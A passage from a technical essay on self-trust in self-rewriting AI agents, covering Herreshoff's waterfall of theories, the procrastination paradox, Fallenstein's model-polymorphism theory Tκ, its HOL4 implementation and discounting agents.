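ψ(n) → (if Tₙ₊₁ proves φ, then φ).

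(As before, φ may contain a variable, and the axiom then covers every number.)

For any particular n, a computer can check whether ψ(n) is true. If ZF is consistent, ψ(n) is true for every n, so PA proves ψ(0), ψ(1), ψ(2) and so on, each by a separate calculation. Every Tₙ can therefore prove its condition and conclude that Tₙ₊₁ is sound. But "ψ(n) holds for every n" is the statement that ZF is consistent, which PA cannot prove. So PA can't prove that every link in the chain holds, and the argument against the naive chain no longer works.

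This seems to be what the agent needed. An agent at T₀ can approve a successor at T₁, which can approve one at T₂, and so on without end. The theories get weaker, as they do on the ladder, but they all remain stronger than PA. Every Tₙ proves the soundness of a theory that contains PA, and can therefore prove Goodstein's theorem, which an agent on a ladder from PA can no longer prove when it reaches the bottom.

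The chain is consistent if ZF is. Most of the proof takes place inside ZF, under the assumption that ZF is *inconsistent*.

On that assumption, some number encodes a contradiction in ZF. Let n be the smallest one. Then in the list ψ(0), ψ(1), ψ(2), ..., the first false statement is ψ(n). PA can refute ψ(n) by calculation, so an axiom that begins "if ψ(n)" adds nothing to PA, and Tₙ has the same theorems as PA. Since ψ(n−1) is true, Tₙ₋₁ amounts to PA plus the reflection schema for PA. Tₙ₋₂ adds the reflection schema for that theory, and so on up to T₀, which is level n of an ordinary ladder built on PA. ZF can define truth for statements of arithmetic, and with this it proves that every level of that ladder is sound and therefore consistent.

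So ZF proves "if ZF is inconsistent, then T₀ is consistent". Turned round, this becomes "if T₀ is inconsistent, then ZF is consistent".

Now we reason outside ZF and suppose that T₀ is inconsistent. Then ZF proves that T₀ is inconsistent, because the derivation of a contradiction can be written out in ZF. By the statement just derived, ZF also proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's second theorem ZF is inconsistent. Therefore, if ZF is consistent, so is T₀. T₀ proves that T₁ is consistent, and this is true because it is a Π1 statement and T₀ is consistent. The same argument shows that T₂ is consistent, and so on for the later theories.

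Łełyk and Walsh give essentially the same proof for a chain due to the logician Albert Visser. In that chain, too, each theory proves every instance of the reflection schema for the next, unless a proof of a contradiction in ZF has appeared by that point.

### What the agent at the top believes

The waterfall is consistent, but T₀ proves that some ψ(n) is false. In other words, it proves that ZF is inconsistent.

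This follows from the collapse of the naive chain. We add the axiom "ZF is consistent" to every theory in the waterfall and call the enlarged theories U₀, U₁, U₂, …. In Uₙ the condition ψ(n) holds by the new axiom, so Uₙ trusts Tₙ₊₁ completely.

Uₙ also proves that Uₙ₊₁ is consistent. If Uₙ₊₁ were inconsistent, then Tₙ₊₁ would refute the added axiom, and so prove that ZF is inconsistent. Since Uₙ trusts Tₙ₊₁, Uₙ could conclude that ZF is inconsistent, which contradicts one of its axioms.

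This reasoning works in PA for all n at once, because the new axiom guarantees every condition. As shown earlier, every theory in such a chain is inconsistent. So T₀ plus "ZF is consistent" leads to a contradiction, which means that T₀ proves that ZF is inconsistent. The same is true of every later theory in the chain.

If ZF is consistent, then every theory in the waterfall is consistent but proves a false statement about ZF, just as W, from the first section, proves one about PA. Because of this unsoundness, Fallenstein builds a different chain in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*. Each theory in that chain trusts the next only about Π1 statements, which allows all of them to be sound.

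An agent that reasons in T₀ therefore holds a false belief about its descendants. It believes that the condition ψ(n) will fail at some step n, and that the agent at that step will be reasoning in plain PA, with no grounds to trust a successor. So it is sure that the chain of agents that can trust their successors is finite, even though it can rule out any specific length for that chain.

This belief makes procrastination reasonable from the agent's point of view. On a finite ladder, waiting does no harm, because the agent at the bottom will press the button. So the agent at T₀ waits. The agent at T₁ is equally sure that the ladder ends somewhere below it, so it waits too. Nobody ever presses the button, even though each agent has a valid proof, in a consistent theory, that someone will press it later.

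A false belief of this kind can also cause harm in problems that don't involve buttons. Suppose the agent can choose between two machines. The first does a useful job today with a probability of 99%. The second searches for a contradiction in ZF and does the same job when it finds one. If the agent doesn't care when the job gets done, it will choose the second machine, because it can prove that the search will succeed.

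Replacing ZF with something the agent will never need to think about would not remove the belief that matters for the button, which is that the agent's line of successors comes to an end. The construction works with other conditions ψ(n), so the false belief could be about some obscure piece of mathematics instead. But the derivation above goes through in the same way, so T₀ would still prove that ψ(n) fails for some n, and hence that the line ends.

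### No endless chain of full trust is sound

Perhaps someone cleverer could find a chain that doesn't depend on conditions like ψ(n) at all. Yudkowsky, in *The Procrastination Paradox*, a short technical note from a December 2013 workshop, reports a theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong that rules this out:

*If every theory in an endless chain extends PA and proves the next theory sound, then every theory in the chain has only nonstandard models.*

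A theory with no standard model is not sound. The chain must be describable in arithmetic, for example because a program can list its theories. This is a mild restriction, since an agent that can't work out which theory its successor uses has no good basis for approving it.

The button problem provides a short proof. Each agent n has the theory Tₙ, and G(n) is the statement "some agent after agent n presses the button". The diagonal lemma lets us define the agents so that agent n presses if and only if Tₙ does not prove G(n). We now reason in Tₙ about agent n+1.

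1. Either agent n+1 presses or it doesn't.
2. If it presses, then some agent after agent n presses, so G(n) is true.
3. If it doesn't press, then Tₙ₊₁ proves G(n+1), by the rule. Since Tₙ₊₁ is sound, G(n+1) is true, and some agent after agent n+1 presses. That agent also comes after agent n, so G(n) is true.
4. So G(n) is true.

Tₙ proves each of these lines, because it includes a description of the rule and proves that Tₙ₊₁ is sound. So for every n, Tₙ proves G(n). But then, by the rule, no agent presses the button, so G(n) is false for every n. Every theory in the chain therefore proves something false about the ordinary numbers.

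These agents are idealized, because no finite search can establish that Tₙ doesn't prove G(n). The theorem doesn't depend on building them, because the rule is a definition in arithmetic that the theories can prove statements about.

This proof uses only the facts that each theory trusts the next and that the chain never ends. It doesn't use ZF or any condition like ψ(n). Any chain with these two properties therefore has a false belief, like the waterfall's, about whether some later agent does the job, so the waterfall's false belief was not a defect of Herreshoff's particular construction. A designer can keep full trust and soundness by letting the chain end, as on the ladder, or keep soundness and an endless chain by having each agent trust its successor less.

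### How much trust is too much

The proof uses trust in the next theory only when that theory proves one of the statements G(n). These are Σ2 statements, which have the form "there is an x such that every y passes this checkable test". Here x is an agent that presses, and the test is that y does not encode a proof that would make that agent wait.

Łełyk and Walsh report a theorem by Fedor Pakhomov and Walsh at exactly this level. A theory is 2-consistent if it proves no false Σ2 statements or, equivalently, contradicts no true statement of the form "for every x there is a y that passes this checkable test". Pakhomov and Walsh proved that no program can list an endless chain of 2-consistent theories in which each proves the 2-consistency of the next.

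Their proof doesn't mention agents or buttons. Let DS be the statement that there is such a chain. Assume DS, and remove the first theory, T₀, from the chain. The remaining theories still form an endless chain in which each proves the next one 2-consistent. This is a true statement of the form "for every x there is a y", so T₀ can't contradict it. T₀ also proves that T₁, the new first theory, is 2-consistent. So T₀ is consistent with everything DS requires of the shortened chain, and therefore with DS itself. Since T₀ contains basic arithmetic, basic arithmetic plus DS is consistent.

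We have just used basic arithmetic plus DS to prove that basic arithmetic plus DS is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, this combination must be inconsistent, so there is no such chain. *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis* (2018) uses a similar argument for theories about sets of numbers as well as numbers.

The result changes if we lower the level of trust by one step. *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) states that a program can list an endless chain of theories, each of which proves no false Σ1 statements and proves that the next theory doesn't either. This is surprising, because for ordinary machines "someone presses the button at some time" is a Σ1 statement. Why don't the agents in this chain procrastinate for ever?

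Suppose each agent searches for a proof that a later agent will press the button, and presses it itself if it hasn't found one by some time limit. A computer can now work out what each agent does, so G(n) is Σ1. The four lines above still hold, and every Tₙ proves G(n). But this time G(n) must be true, because the theories prove no false Σ1 statements. So some agent presses the button, even though its theory proves that a later agent will. It must have run out of time before it found the proof.

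In this chain the proofs eventually become too long for any time limit of this sort. In the waterfall they stay fairly short, because agent n only has to check that a single number doesn't encode a contradiction, so a modest limit that grows with n lets every agent wait. The Σ1 chain is at best a weak solution, because its agents leave the button alone for as long as they can find a proof that lets them wait, and nothing in the construction keeps the wait short.

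Łełyk and Walsh show that endless chains of 2-consistent theories exist if no program has to be able to list them, though no agent could use such a chain. Their existence also depends on how one describes the chain in arithmetic. *On the hierarchy of natural theories* states that for sufficiently strong theories about sets of numbers, and a correspondingly stronger kind of soundness, there is no endless chain, computable or not.

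### The resemblance to Yablo's paradox

The agents' rule looks much like a paradox that Stephen Yablo published in 1993. The paradox involves an endless list of sentences, each stating that all later sentences are false. If any sentence is true, then the next one is false, but it must also be true, because every sentence after it is false. So no sentence can be true. But if they are all false, then the first one is true. The sentences can't be consistently labelled true or false, even though none of them refers to itself.

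The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Yablo Paradox* compares this to a question that Saul Kripke raised in 1975. Standard methods allow an endless chain of languages, each of which can define truth for the next. Kripke did not know whether such a chain could produce "ungrounded" sentences, whose truth can never be traced back to anything outside the chain. A chain of theories that each prove the next one sound has the same kind of structure, with soundness in place of a definition of truth.

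When provability replaces truth, the paradox becomes a theorem, much as the Santa Claus argument became Löb's theorem. *Yablo’s Paradox And Arithmetical Incompleteness* (2011) makes this replacement within a single theory. It turns Henkin's sentence "I am provable" into an endless list of sentences, each about the later ones, and uses Löb's theorem to show that they are provable. The agents' beliefs in the button problem are provable in a similar way, and they are false but not contradictory.

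### Should an endless future count?

Some readers of the Alignment Forum post find it hard to take the paradox seriously. Many methods of reasoning break down when an agent can put things off without limit, and one reader asks for a realistic, finite situation in which leaving a task to successors leads to a bad decision. Another correctly points out that someone will eventually press the button if the universe is finite, or if the first agent builds a well-founded order into its successors, as in the ladder.

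The reply in the comments is that a person sees immediately, even in the infinite case, that the only way to get the button pressed is to press it. If a formal agent misses this, its formalism leaves out some part of how people reason, and we should want to know which part before we rely on the formalism. This reply alone might not persuade someone who thinks infinite cases are too unlikely to matter.

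The waterfall strengthens the reply. The agent at T₀ believes that its future is finite, and it waits for the same reason as an agent on a real ladder. It can't distinguish a very long ladder from the waterfall, because every check it can run gives the same result for both. A guarantee that holds only for finite lines of successors is of little use to an agent that doesn't know how long its own line will be, whereas pressing the button now works whether the line is finite or endless.

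## An agent that plans for an unknown finite number of steps

Fallenstein found a way for an agent to keep the same theory through any number of rewrites. The agent plans for a finite number of future steps, but its theory does not specify the number.

### A game of rewrites

The idea first appeared in 2012 in Fallenstein's post *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1*. Yudkowsky's open problem was how an AI could keep rewriting itself without trusting mathematics a little less each time. Fallenstein turned it into a game that starts with a score of 1. In each round, an opponent presents a program, and there are three options: take the winnings, double the score and continue, or self-destruct and lose everything. The player chooses in the first round, and in each later round the program from the previous round chooses.

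The opponent tries to cause a self-destruction. So the player should double only on programs that never self-destruct, those programs should also double only on programs that never self-destruct, and so on. Agents on the ladder of theories can do this only until the programs reach level 0.

Fallenstein's solution starts with a definition of safety for a given number of steps. Every program is safe for 0 steps. A program is safe for n+1 steps if it never self-destructs and doubles only on programs that are safe for n steps.

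### The constant κ

We add a new symbol κ (the Greek letter kappa) to the language of PA. It stands for a natural number, but no axiom gives its value. The theory Tκ consists of PA plus the following axiom for every formula φ(x), which may itself mention κ:

*If κ > 0, then for every number n, if Tκ proves φ(n), then φ(n) holds with κ − 1 in place of κ.*

For example, suppose Tκ proves that a machine stays in a room for κ steps. Then Tκ can conclude that, if κ > 0, the machine stays there for κ − 1 steps. An agent that reasons in Tκ can therefore rely on Tκ's proofs, but its conclusion covers one step fewer than the proof.

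Tκ is sound in the sense that, for every natural number k, all its axioms are true of the ordinary numbers when κ stands for k. Fallenstein's second post, *How to cheat Löb's Theorem*, proves this by induction on k.

- **κ = 0.** The axioms of PA are true. Every new axiom begins "if κ > 0", so it holds trivially.
- **From k to k+1.** Suppose all the axioms are true when κ stands for k. Then so is every theorem. Now let κ stand for k+1, and suppose that Tκ proves φ(n). This theorem is true when κ stands for k. But "φ(n) with κ − 1 in place of κ" means the same thing when κ is k+1 as φ(n) does when κ is k. So it is true, and the new axiom holds.

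The second step works because a proof is just a string of symbols, so whether Tκ proves φ(n) doesn't depend on which number we choose for κ.

Löb's theorem still applies to Tκ, but it causes no problem. If φ is ⊥, the new axiom becomes "if κ > 0, then Tκ is consistent". By Gödel's second theorem, Tκ therefore can't prove that κ > 0. The soundness proof already showed this, because all the axioms are true when κ is 0. For the same reason, Tκ can't rule out any other value of κ.

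Tκ is also weaker than it looks, because it proves nothing about ordinary arithmetic that PA doesn't prove. If we replace κ with 0 throughout a proof in Tκ, the new axioms become trivial and we get a proof in PA. For instance, Tκ can't prove Goodstein's theorem, although it can prove "if κ > 0, then every Goodstein sequence reaches 0".

In effect, an agent with this theory is on some level of a ladder but doesn't know which. Fallenstein called this the "parametric polymorphism trick", after a feature of programming languages that lets one piece of code work for many types of data. A function that returns its input unchanged can even take itself as input, because the inner and outer copies have different types. Later papers call the construction "model polymorphism".

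### Approving a successor with the same theory

Let A be an agent that doubles on a program p only if it finds a proof in Tκ that p is safe for κ steps. If it finds no such proof within a very large limit, it takes its winnings. When the opponent presents A with A's own program, A can reason in Tκ as follows.

1. A never self-destructs, because its program never chooses that move.
2. If A doubles on p, then Tκ proves "p is safe for κ steps".
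3. So if κ > 0, then p is safe for κ − 1 steps, by the new axiom.
4. So if κ > 0, A never self-destructs and doubles only on programs that are safe for κ − 1 steps. This means that A is safe for κ steps.
5. If κ = 0, A is safe for κ steps trivially.
6. So A is safe for κ steps.

A must prove line 6 before it doubles on itself. The successor uses the same theory and can approve its own successor by the same proof. The proof is short and doesn't depend on A's search limit, so A also accepts a version of itself that searches much further. A doesn't have to predict which programs that version will accept, so the design satisfies the Vingean principle.

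The axiom includes a variable because line 3 has to cover all programs p. Fallenstein's first post on the construction carries a warning that its proof has a problem. The second has a note that its axioms don't allow variables, which again put the agent's approval of itself in doubt. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 paper gives a version of the construction that includes variables.

From outside the theory, we can draw a stronger conclusion than A can. Line 6 is true for every value of κ, so A is safe for any number of steps, and therefore forever. In ordinary mathematics, a proof about an arbitrary number is a proof about all numbers. Tκ can't generalize this way because it has special axioms about κ.

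If A's search has no limit, A can't even prove that it is safe for 2 steps. That would require proving that Tκ never approves a program that self-destructs. An inconsistent theory would approve every program, so this would also prove that Tκ is consistent. A has to treat κ as a fixed but unknown bound, even though we know that no particular bound matters.

### Why the agent presses the button

Fallenstein's two posts do not discuss the button problem, but we can apply their rule to it by giving the agent a deadline. At each step, the agent wants someone to press the button now or during the next κ steps. Let W(κ) be the statement "some later agent presses the button within the next κ steps". The agent waits only if it has a proof of W(κ) in Tκ, and otherwise it presses. If it waits, the next agent follows the same rule, counting κ steps from its own position.

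Suppose first that κ is 0. No later step counts, so W(0) is false, and waiting would be a mistake.

If κ is 1, only the next step counts. If the next agent waited, it would have a proof of W(κ), and by the new axiom W(0) would be true from its position. But W(0) is always false. So the next agent presses the button, and W(1) is true.

Suppose κ is 2. If the next agent presses the button, it meets the deadline. If it waits, it has a proof of W(κ), so W(1) is true from its position and someone presses the button one step later, which also meets the deadline. W(2) is therefore true in both cases.

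The same argument works for every larger number, and Tκ can carry it out in general, so it proves "if κ > 0, then W(κ)". This reasoning led the self-trusting agent to wait forever, but here it is correct. The κ agent still doesn't wait, because it needs to prove W(κ) without the condition. If Tκ proved W(κ), then W(κ) would have to be true when κ is 0, and it isn't. So the agent has no proof that waiting is fine, and it presses the button immediately.

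*Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, a summary of discussions at a MIRI workshop, lists model polymorphism as a solution to both the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox. Unlike an agent that uses plain ZFC, the κ agent can approve a harmless successor and still press the button. It also avoids the waterfall's false conclusion that the line of successors must end, because everything it proves about ordinary arithmetic is true.

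The agent presumably has at least one more step to live, which is a reason to add the axiom κ > 0. If the enlarged theory trusts itself in the same way as before, it proves its own consistency and is therefore inconsistent. If it trusts only the original Tκ, it is consistent, but the agent waits once and leaves the button to a successor with the weaker theory, which brings back the ladder. Fallenstein's first post considers adding κ > 1, κ > 2, κ > 3 and so on to an early version of the theory. The result is consistent, because any proof uses only finitely many of these axioms, but κ then cannot be an ordinary number.

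### What the unknown bound costs

The possibility that κ is 0 makes the agent press the button, but it can also make the agent turn down good investments. Suppose the agent can pay 1 now and receive 100 at the next step. It counts only what happens now and in the next κ steps, and it acts only if it can prove that acting will do at least as well as doing nothing. If κ is 0, it counts the payment but not the return. Because the agent can't rule this out, it can't prove that investing will do at least as well as doing nothing, so it doesn't invest.

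So the construction works best for goals of the form "nothing bad ever happens". An agent that is safe for k steps, for every k, is safe forever, so we lose nothing by asking for a proof about κ. But if an action's drawbacks come before its benefits, it has to be acceptable at every possible cut-off, including an immediate one. A designer could add an estimate of what the agent's position is worth at the cut-off, as a chess program does when it stops searching, but the agent's guarantee would then be only as good as the estimate.

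Fallenstein had similar doubts from the start, asking in *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1* whether the trick is "just a hack". Fallenstein also found the proof too closely tied to the rounds of the game and was unsure whether the idea carries over to agents that maximize expected utility. The investment example suggests this last worry was justified. The logic carries over, but cutting off the utility at κ changes what the agent is trying to achieve.

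In the comments on that post, Wei Dai suggested a simpler kind of solution, a program that recognizes programs provably equivalent to itself, which also does well in the game. Yudkowsky objected that all the solutions of this kind he had considered treat "modify myself" differently from "do something in the world". An agent that built a copy of itself out of transistors could not give the copy the same special treatment. The κ rule needs no such exception, because an agent using it can judge every action, including building a machine, by the action's provable consequences.

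But the κ agent does treat its successors specially in another way, because it trusts an exact copy of itself about future decisions but not about the decision it faces now. Yudkowsky argued at the workshop that this fails the spirit of self-trust, since the agent trusts its later versions only because they are later. The κ agent can use a successor's conclusions only after replacing κ with κ − 1. Its code stays the same, but the passage of time has the effect that the ladder agent achieves by rewriting itself.

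This description is fair, and it matters if we want an agent to trust its own reasoning in general. It matters less if we only want the agent to keep running safely, because it only has to approve later successors.

### Other ways to limit the theory

Limiting the length of proofs instead of the number of future steps doesn't avoid Löb's theorem. Real agents can read only short proofs, but *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) proves a version of the theorem for proofs of bounded length. Roughly, if a theory proves, for every k, that p(k) is true whenever it has a proof shorter than a certain limit, and the limit grows fast enough with k, then the theory proves p(k) for all sufficiently large k. So trusting one's own short proofs has much the same consequences as trusting all of them. Tκ avoids the problem because each use of trust lowers κ, whatever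 the length of the proof.

The logician Dan Willard found a more drastic way around Gödel's second theorem. His "self-verifying" arithmetics can prove their own consistency, and some of them are consistent. They do this by giving up facts about numbers that PA assumes. The versions that handle ordinary proofs don't prove that every number has a successor. They use operations that never produce a number larger than their inputs, such as subtraction and division, and express "3 + 5 = 8" as "8 − 5 = 3".

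The usual proofs of Gödel's and Löb's theorems need a theory that can prove that larger numbers exist. Fact P3 in the proof of Löb's theorem is that if A has a proof, the theory can prove that it has one. The proof that A has a proof is much longer than the proof of A, so its code is a much larger number. A theory that can't prove that larger numbers exist can't carry out this step in general.

Willard's theories can still contain much mathematics, including suitably translated versions of all the Π1 theorems of PA. But an agent has little use for a theory that can't prove that every time step has a next one. Believing in its own consistency would also give the agent only limited help, because to conclude that its Π1 theorems are true, it would need to know that a calculation could refute any false one. That calculation may involve numbers so large that the theory leaves their existence open.

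Tκ makes the opposite trade, keeping all of PA but leaving open how far the agent can trust itself. This seems much better for an agent that must plan, since the agent can still do ordinary mathematics about the future.

### Model polymorphism in a theorem prover

Fallenstein and Kumar extended their work in the theorem prover HOL4 to include model polymorphism. Their basic reflection principle justifies only one step of trust, because proofs inside the copy of HOL can't use the large-cardinal assumption behind it. A system that keeps replacing itself needs a principle it can use repeatedly.

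They describe an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can replace itself with an updated version. Safe(t, v) means that system v, and any updates it permits, behave safely for t updates. LC(t) is roughly the assumption that there are t strongly inaccessible cardinals, each larger than the one before. The system installs an update v only if it comes with a proof in HOL of

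*for every t, if LC(t), then Safe(t, v).*

Fallenstein and Kumar's software proves that, if HOL has such a proof, then

*for every t, if LC(t+1), then Safe(t, v).*

To be safe for t+1 updates, the original system must accept only updates that are safe for t updates. The second statement guarantees this if LC(t+1) is true. So once the designers have verified the system's own behaviour apart from its updates, they can prove that it is safe for any number of updates t, assuming LC(t). This is the same condition that the system requires of its updates, so an update can use the same kind of argument to justify keeping the general replacement mechanism. Each step of trust uses up one cardinal, but it also reduces the number of remaining updates by one.

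The software automates the logical part of this. It translates a suitable statement into the copy of HOL, builds a model in which the translation means the same as the original, and proves the reflection principle for the statement. Fallenstein and Kumar did not build the operating system, and Safe stands for whatever property a designer wants.

They also had to assume LC(t) for every t, which they note holds in a model built from a Mahlo cardinal, a still larger kind of infinity that set theorists commonly study. Tκ needs no such assumption because its limited self-trust is an axiom, which ordinary set theory can prove sound. In HOL4, the trust is a theorem about models, and each further step needs a larger model.

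The existing theorem prover Milawa avoids this drawback by allowing its entire proof checker to be replaced only after a proof that the old checker could already prove everything the new one can. Fallenstein and Kumar suggest an extensible version of HOL that would require only a proof that the new checker's theorems are true. This would allow stronger replacements but require stronger assumptions.

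MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the HOL work, says it was done because people who study only the theory may misjudge where the engineering difficulties lie. The most important unexpected difficulty came from HOL's own polymorphism. A single HOL definition can have many versions for different types of data, and the software has to make the relevant versions agree inside and outside the copy.

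The next goal was to build toy agents that reason in this way. In *The Problem of Self-Referential Reasoning in Self-Improving AI*, Creighton (2019) interviewed Kumar about the attempt, which used a simulated environment called Botworld. Kumar's team built much of the necessary infrastructure and learned more about what the full theorem and a prototype agent would require, but finished neither. Kumar thought proving a theorem about several steps of self-reflection in HOL had been a massive undertaking. The attempt shows that a half-page proof on paper can be very hard to turn into a working agent, though this doesn't count against the logic of the construction.

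There has been little later work on the construction. LessWrong's *tiling agents* page lists a May 2014 post by the user Squark on a "transfinite" version. One obstacle to replacing the number κ with an infinite ordinal is that the axiom relies on κ − 1, and the ordinal ω has no ordinal immediately before it.

Payor (2025), in *Working through a small tiling result*, uses a different approach, in which the agent proves that there will be safety proofs in the future instead of proving safety directly. The agent can therefore approve a successor without first asserting that whatever the successor proves is true. Payor traces this approach to a suggestion made 13 years earlier.

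## An agent that discounts the future

The κ agent turns down good investments because it counts nothing after a cut-off that might come immediately. A discounting agent counts every future step but gives later steps less weight. With a discount factor of 0.9, a benefit is worth 90% as much if it comes one step later and 81% as much if it comes two steps later. Economists use discounting routinely, partly because it keeps infinite sums finite. For an agent that acts on proofs, discounting also reduces the trust it needs in its successors to a level that an endless chain of sound theories can supply.

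### Trust about Π1 statements only

Fallenstein's chain of sound theories came out of work with Paul Christiano at a MIRI workshop in December 2013. It makes one important change to Herreshoff's waterfall. Let ψ(n) be the statement that n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZFC. Then Fallenstein defines Tₙ as PA plus the single axiom

ψ(n) → (Tₙ₊₁ is consistent).

In the waterfall, Tₙ trusted everything that Tₙ₊₁ proves. Here it asserts only that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent.

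All these theories are consistent if ZFC is, by almost the same proof as for the waterfall. Their soundness follows, since the axioms of PA are true and the one extra axiom of Tₙ is true if Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. This argument fails for the waterfall because a consistent theory can still prove false statements, and an axiom stating that all its theorems are true would then be false.

Believing that a theory is consistent amounts to trusting it about every Π1 statement, that is, every statement of the form "every number passes this checkable test". As the first section explained, a consistent theory that contains PA never proves a false Π1 statement, because it could also refute that statement by calculation. PA can carry out this argument, so Tₙ can use it. Conversely, "0 = 1" is a trivial Π1 statement, so an agent that trusts Tₙ₊₁ about Π1 statements believes that Tₙ₊₁ doesn't prove 0 = 1 and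 is therefore consistent.

This is why the chain is called the "consistency waterfall". Logicians had found such chains long before anyone applied them to agents. Łełyk and Walsh credit Friedman, Smoryński and Solovay with answering a question from Haim Gaifman by finding an endless chain of sound theories that each prove the next one consistent.

The construction doesn't need ZFC. Fallenstein mentions a variant in which ψ(n) is the statement that n does not encode a contradiction in T₀, the first theory of the chain. If T₀ were inconsistent, the chain would end at the first contradiction, and T₀ would be equivalent to some theory in the sequence PA, PA plus "PA is consistent", and so on. So anyone who believes that every theory in that sequence is consistent should believe that T₀ is too. This assumption is much weaker than the consistency of ZFC.

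### What this trust is good for

In the register example from the second section, the parent couldn't approve its successor because it couldn't rule out that their shared theory proved a wrong answer to a multiplication problem. In the new chain, the parent reasons in Tₙ and the successor in Tₙ₊₁. The parent can prove that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, and a consistent theory never proves a wrong answer to a multiplication problem. So the parent approves the successor without solving the problem itself.

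The same reasoning applies to any goal of the form "this never happens". Fallenstein's example is "do not destroy the world", if a computer could check whether the world still exists at time t. If the successor proves in Tₙ₊₁ that its next action meets this goal, the parent can conclude in Tₙ that the action meets the goal. The successor can approve its own successor in the same way, and so on indefinitely.

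The theories get weaker along the chain, but not by much. Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, and Tₙ₊₁ does not. Logicians measure a theory's strength by its proof-theoretic ordinal, which is roughly how complicated a form of induction the theory can justify. Fallenstein points out that this ordinal can't rise from one theory to the next, because Tₙ proves every theorem of Tₙ₊₁. It also can't keep falling, because every descending sequence of ordinals is finite. So it stays the same from some point on, and Fallenstein conjectures that it is the ordinal of PA throughout.

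An agent on this chain can therefore prove not much more than PA can. Each theory in the chain is PA plus a true Π1 statement, and no theory of this form proves Goodstein's theorem. The agent can't prove in advance that the valve from the second section will open for every number the machine might receive. Agents on Herreshoff's waterfall could prove this, but they also believed that ZF is inconsistent.

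The agent also doesn't trust the next agent's proofs that a task will be done at some time. "Someone presses the button at some time" is a Σ1 statement when each agent's actions are computable, and the present agent trusts the next one about Π1 statements only. If the next agent waits because it has proved that someone will press the button, the present agent can't conclude from this that anyone will. It therefore can't use the argument that led the self-trusting agent to wait. If it finds some other proof that a later agent will press the button, then a later agent will press it, because the theory is sound.

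So the agent avoids procrastination, but it would also reject a machine that searches for a cure for a disease if the agent's only reason to expect success was that the machine itself would later prove that the search will end.

The agent could also trust its successor about Σ1 statements, since an earlier section explained that there are endless chains with this property, though not with trust one level higher. In the chain in *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis*, each theory deliberately and falsely asserts that a certain fragment of PA proves a false Σ1 statement. It then trusts the next theory for a number of steps that depends on the size of the code of this nonexistent proof. The false assertion never leads to a false Σ1 theorem.

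A more general construction by Łełyk and Walsh avoids the falsehood, because it adds only true statements to the theories when the starting theory is sound. But the Σ1 chain lets the agents leave the button alone for a very long time, as long as someone presses it in the end. To prevent this, we have to change the agents' goal.

### Comparing discounted sums

Fallenstein and Soares replace the agent's single expected utility with a separate one for each future step. Let A(t) be the expected utility at step t if the agent takes action a now, and F(t) the same for the fallback action. Both lie between 0 and 1. The discount factors γ₀, γ₁, γ₂, … are the weights on each step, and their sum must be finite. For example, with a discount of 0.9 per step, the factors are 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on, and their sum is 10.

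The new target theorem says that the discounted sum for a is at least as large as the discounted sum for the fallback:

γ₀A(0) + γ₁A(1) + γ₂A(2) + … ≥ γ₀F(0) + γ₁F(1) + γ₂F(2) + …

Both sides are infinite sums, so it isn't obvious that a computer could ever refute the inequality. Fallenstein and Soares show that it is equivalent to a statement about finite sums:

*For all M and N,* γ₀A(0) + … + γ_M A(M) + (γ_{M+1} + γ_{M+2} + …) ≥ γ₀F(0) + … + γ_N F(N).

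The left side is the sum of the utilities for action a up to step M, plus the maximum utility of 1 at every later step, so it is an upper limit on the value of a. The right side is the sum of the utilities for the fallback up to step N, with a utility of 0 at every later step, so it is a lower limit on the fallback's value.

If a is at least as good as the fallback, its upper limit never falls below the fallback's lower limit. If a is worse, some finite M and N are large enough to show it, because the two limits get as close as we like to the true values.

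The bracketed part is still an infinite sum, but it equals the total of all the discount factors minus the first M + 1 of them. Fallenstein and Soares assume that this total, the individual discount factors and the utilities are rational numbers that a computer can calculate. A computer can then check the inequality for any given M and N, so the whole statement is Π1.

In the button problem with a discount of 0.9, pressing now is worth 1. If everyone waits for 22 steps, the utility so far is 0 and the remaining discount factors add up to about 0.985, so waiting can be worth at most that much. Even this is an overestimate, because it assumes a utility of 1 at every later step, while the button gives that utility only once. Since 0.985 is less than 1, a calculation covering 22 steps refutes the claim that waiting was at least as good as pressing. Without discounting, no number of steps without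 a press would refute the claim, because a later press would still be worth 1.

An agent that reasons in Tₙ can therefore trust a successor that reasons in Tₙ₊₁ about discounted comparisons. The safety proof from the second section now works. The successor departs from its fallback only if Tₙ₊₁ proves that departing is at least as good, and the agent can conclude in Tₙ that this comparison is true. Fallenstein and Soares state the result without giving every detail of the proof.

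The target theorem has to be that a is at least as good as the fallback, not that it is strictly better. "Strictly better" is a Σ1 claim, because a finite calculation can confirm it if it is true but may never refute it if it is false. This matters for agents such as Gödel machines, which switch only to something better. They could instead require a fixed margin, since "better by at least 0.01" is a Π1 claim, like "at least as good".

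### Discounting without the chain, and the chain without soundness

Discounting alone does not remove the Löbian obstacle. If an agent trusts its own theory, even only for Π1 statements, that theory proves its own consistency and is therefore inconsistent. A discounting agent that uses plain ZFC still can't approve a successor that uses ZFC. It needs a chain of theories and must move one step along the chain with every rewrite, even if it keeps the rest of its program.

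Discounting makes soundness less important. If all the agent's comparisons are Π1, any consistent agent is right whenever it proves that one action is at least as good as another, even if some of its other beliefs are false.

For example, the agent on Herreshoff's waterfall preferred a machine that searches for a contradiction in ZF to one that would do a useful job today with 99% probability. With a discount of 0.9, the agent still believes that the search will succeed one day. But it can check that the search won't succeed at the first step, and from then on the job is worth at most 0.9. So it can prove that the machine that does the job today is better, and it can't prove that the searching machine is at least as good.

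This suggests that the waterfall may be the better chain for an agent that discounts. Its agents can prove Goodstein's theorem, and their false beliefs about ZF can't lead them to a false comparison. I would still be uneasy relying on it, because that guarantee depends on the designer having made every relevant comparison Π1.

The method also needs the utility at each step to be computable. If tomorrow's utility depended on whether some program ever halts, a comparison might have no finite refutation. Heavier discounting wouldn't help, because it only limits the effect of later steps.

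Unlike the κ agent, a discounting agent can accept the investment that costs 1 now and returns 100 at the next step. The finite sums above also have early cut-offs, but they include the most that later steps could add, so an early cut-off can't make an action with later benefits look worse than it is. With a discount of 0.9, the investment is worth 90 − 1 = 89, and the agent can prove this by calculation.

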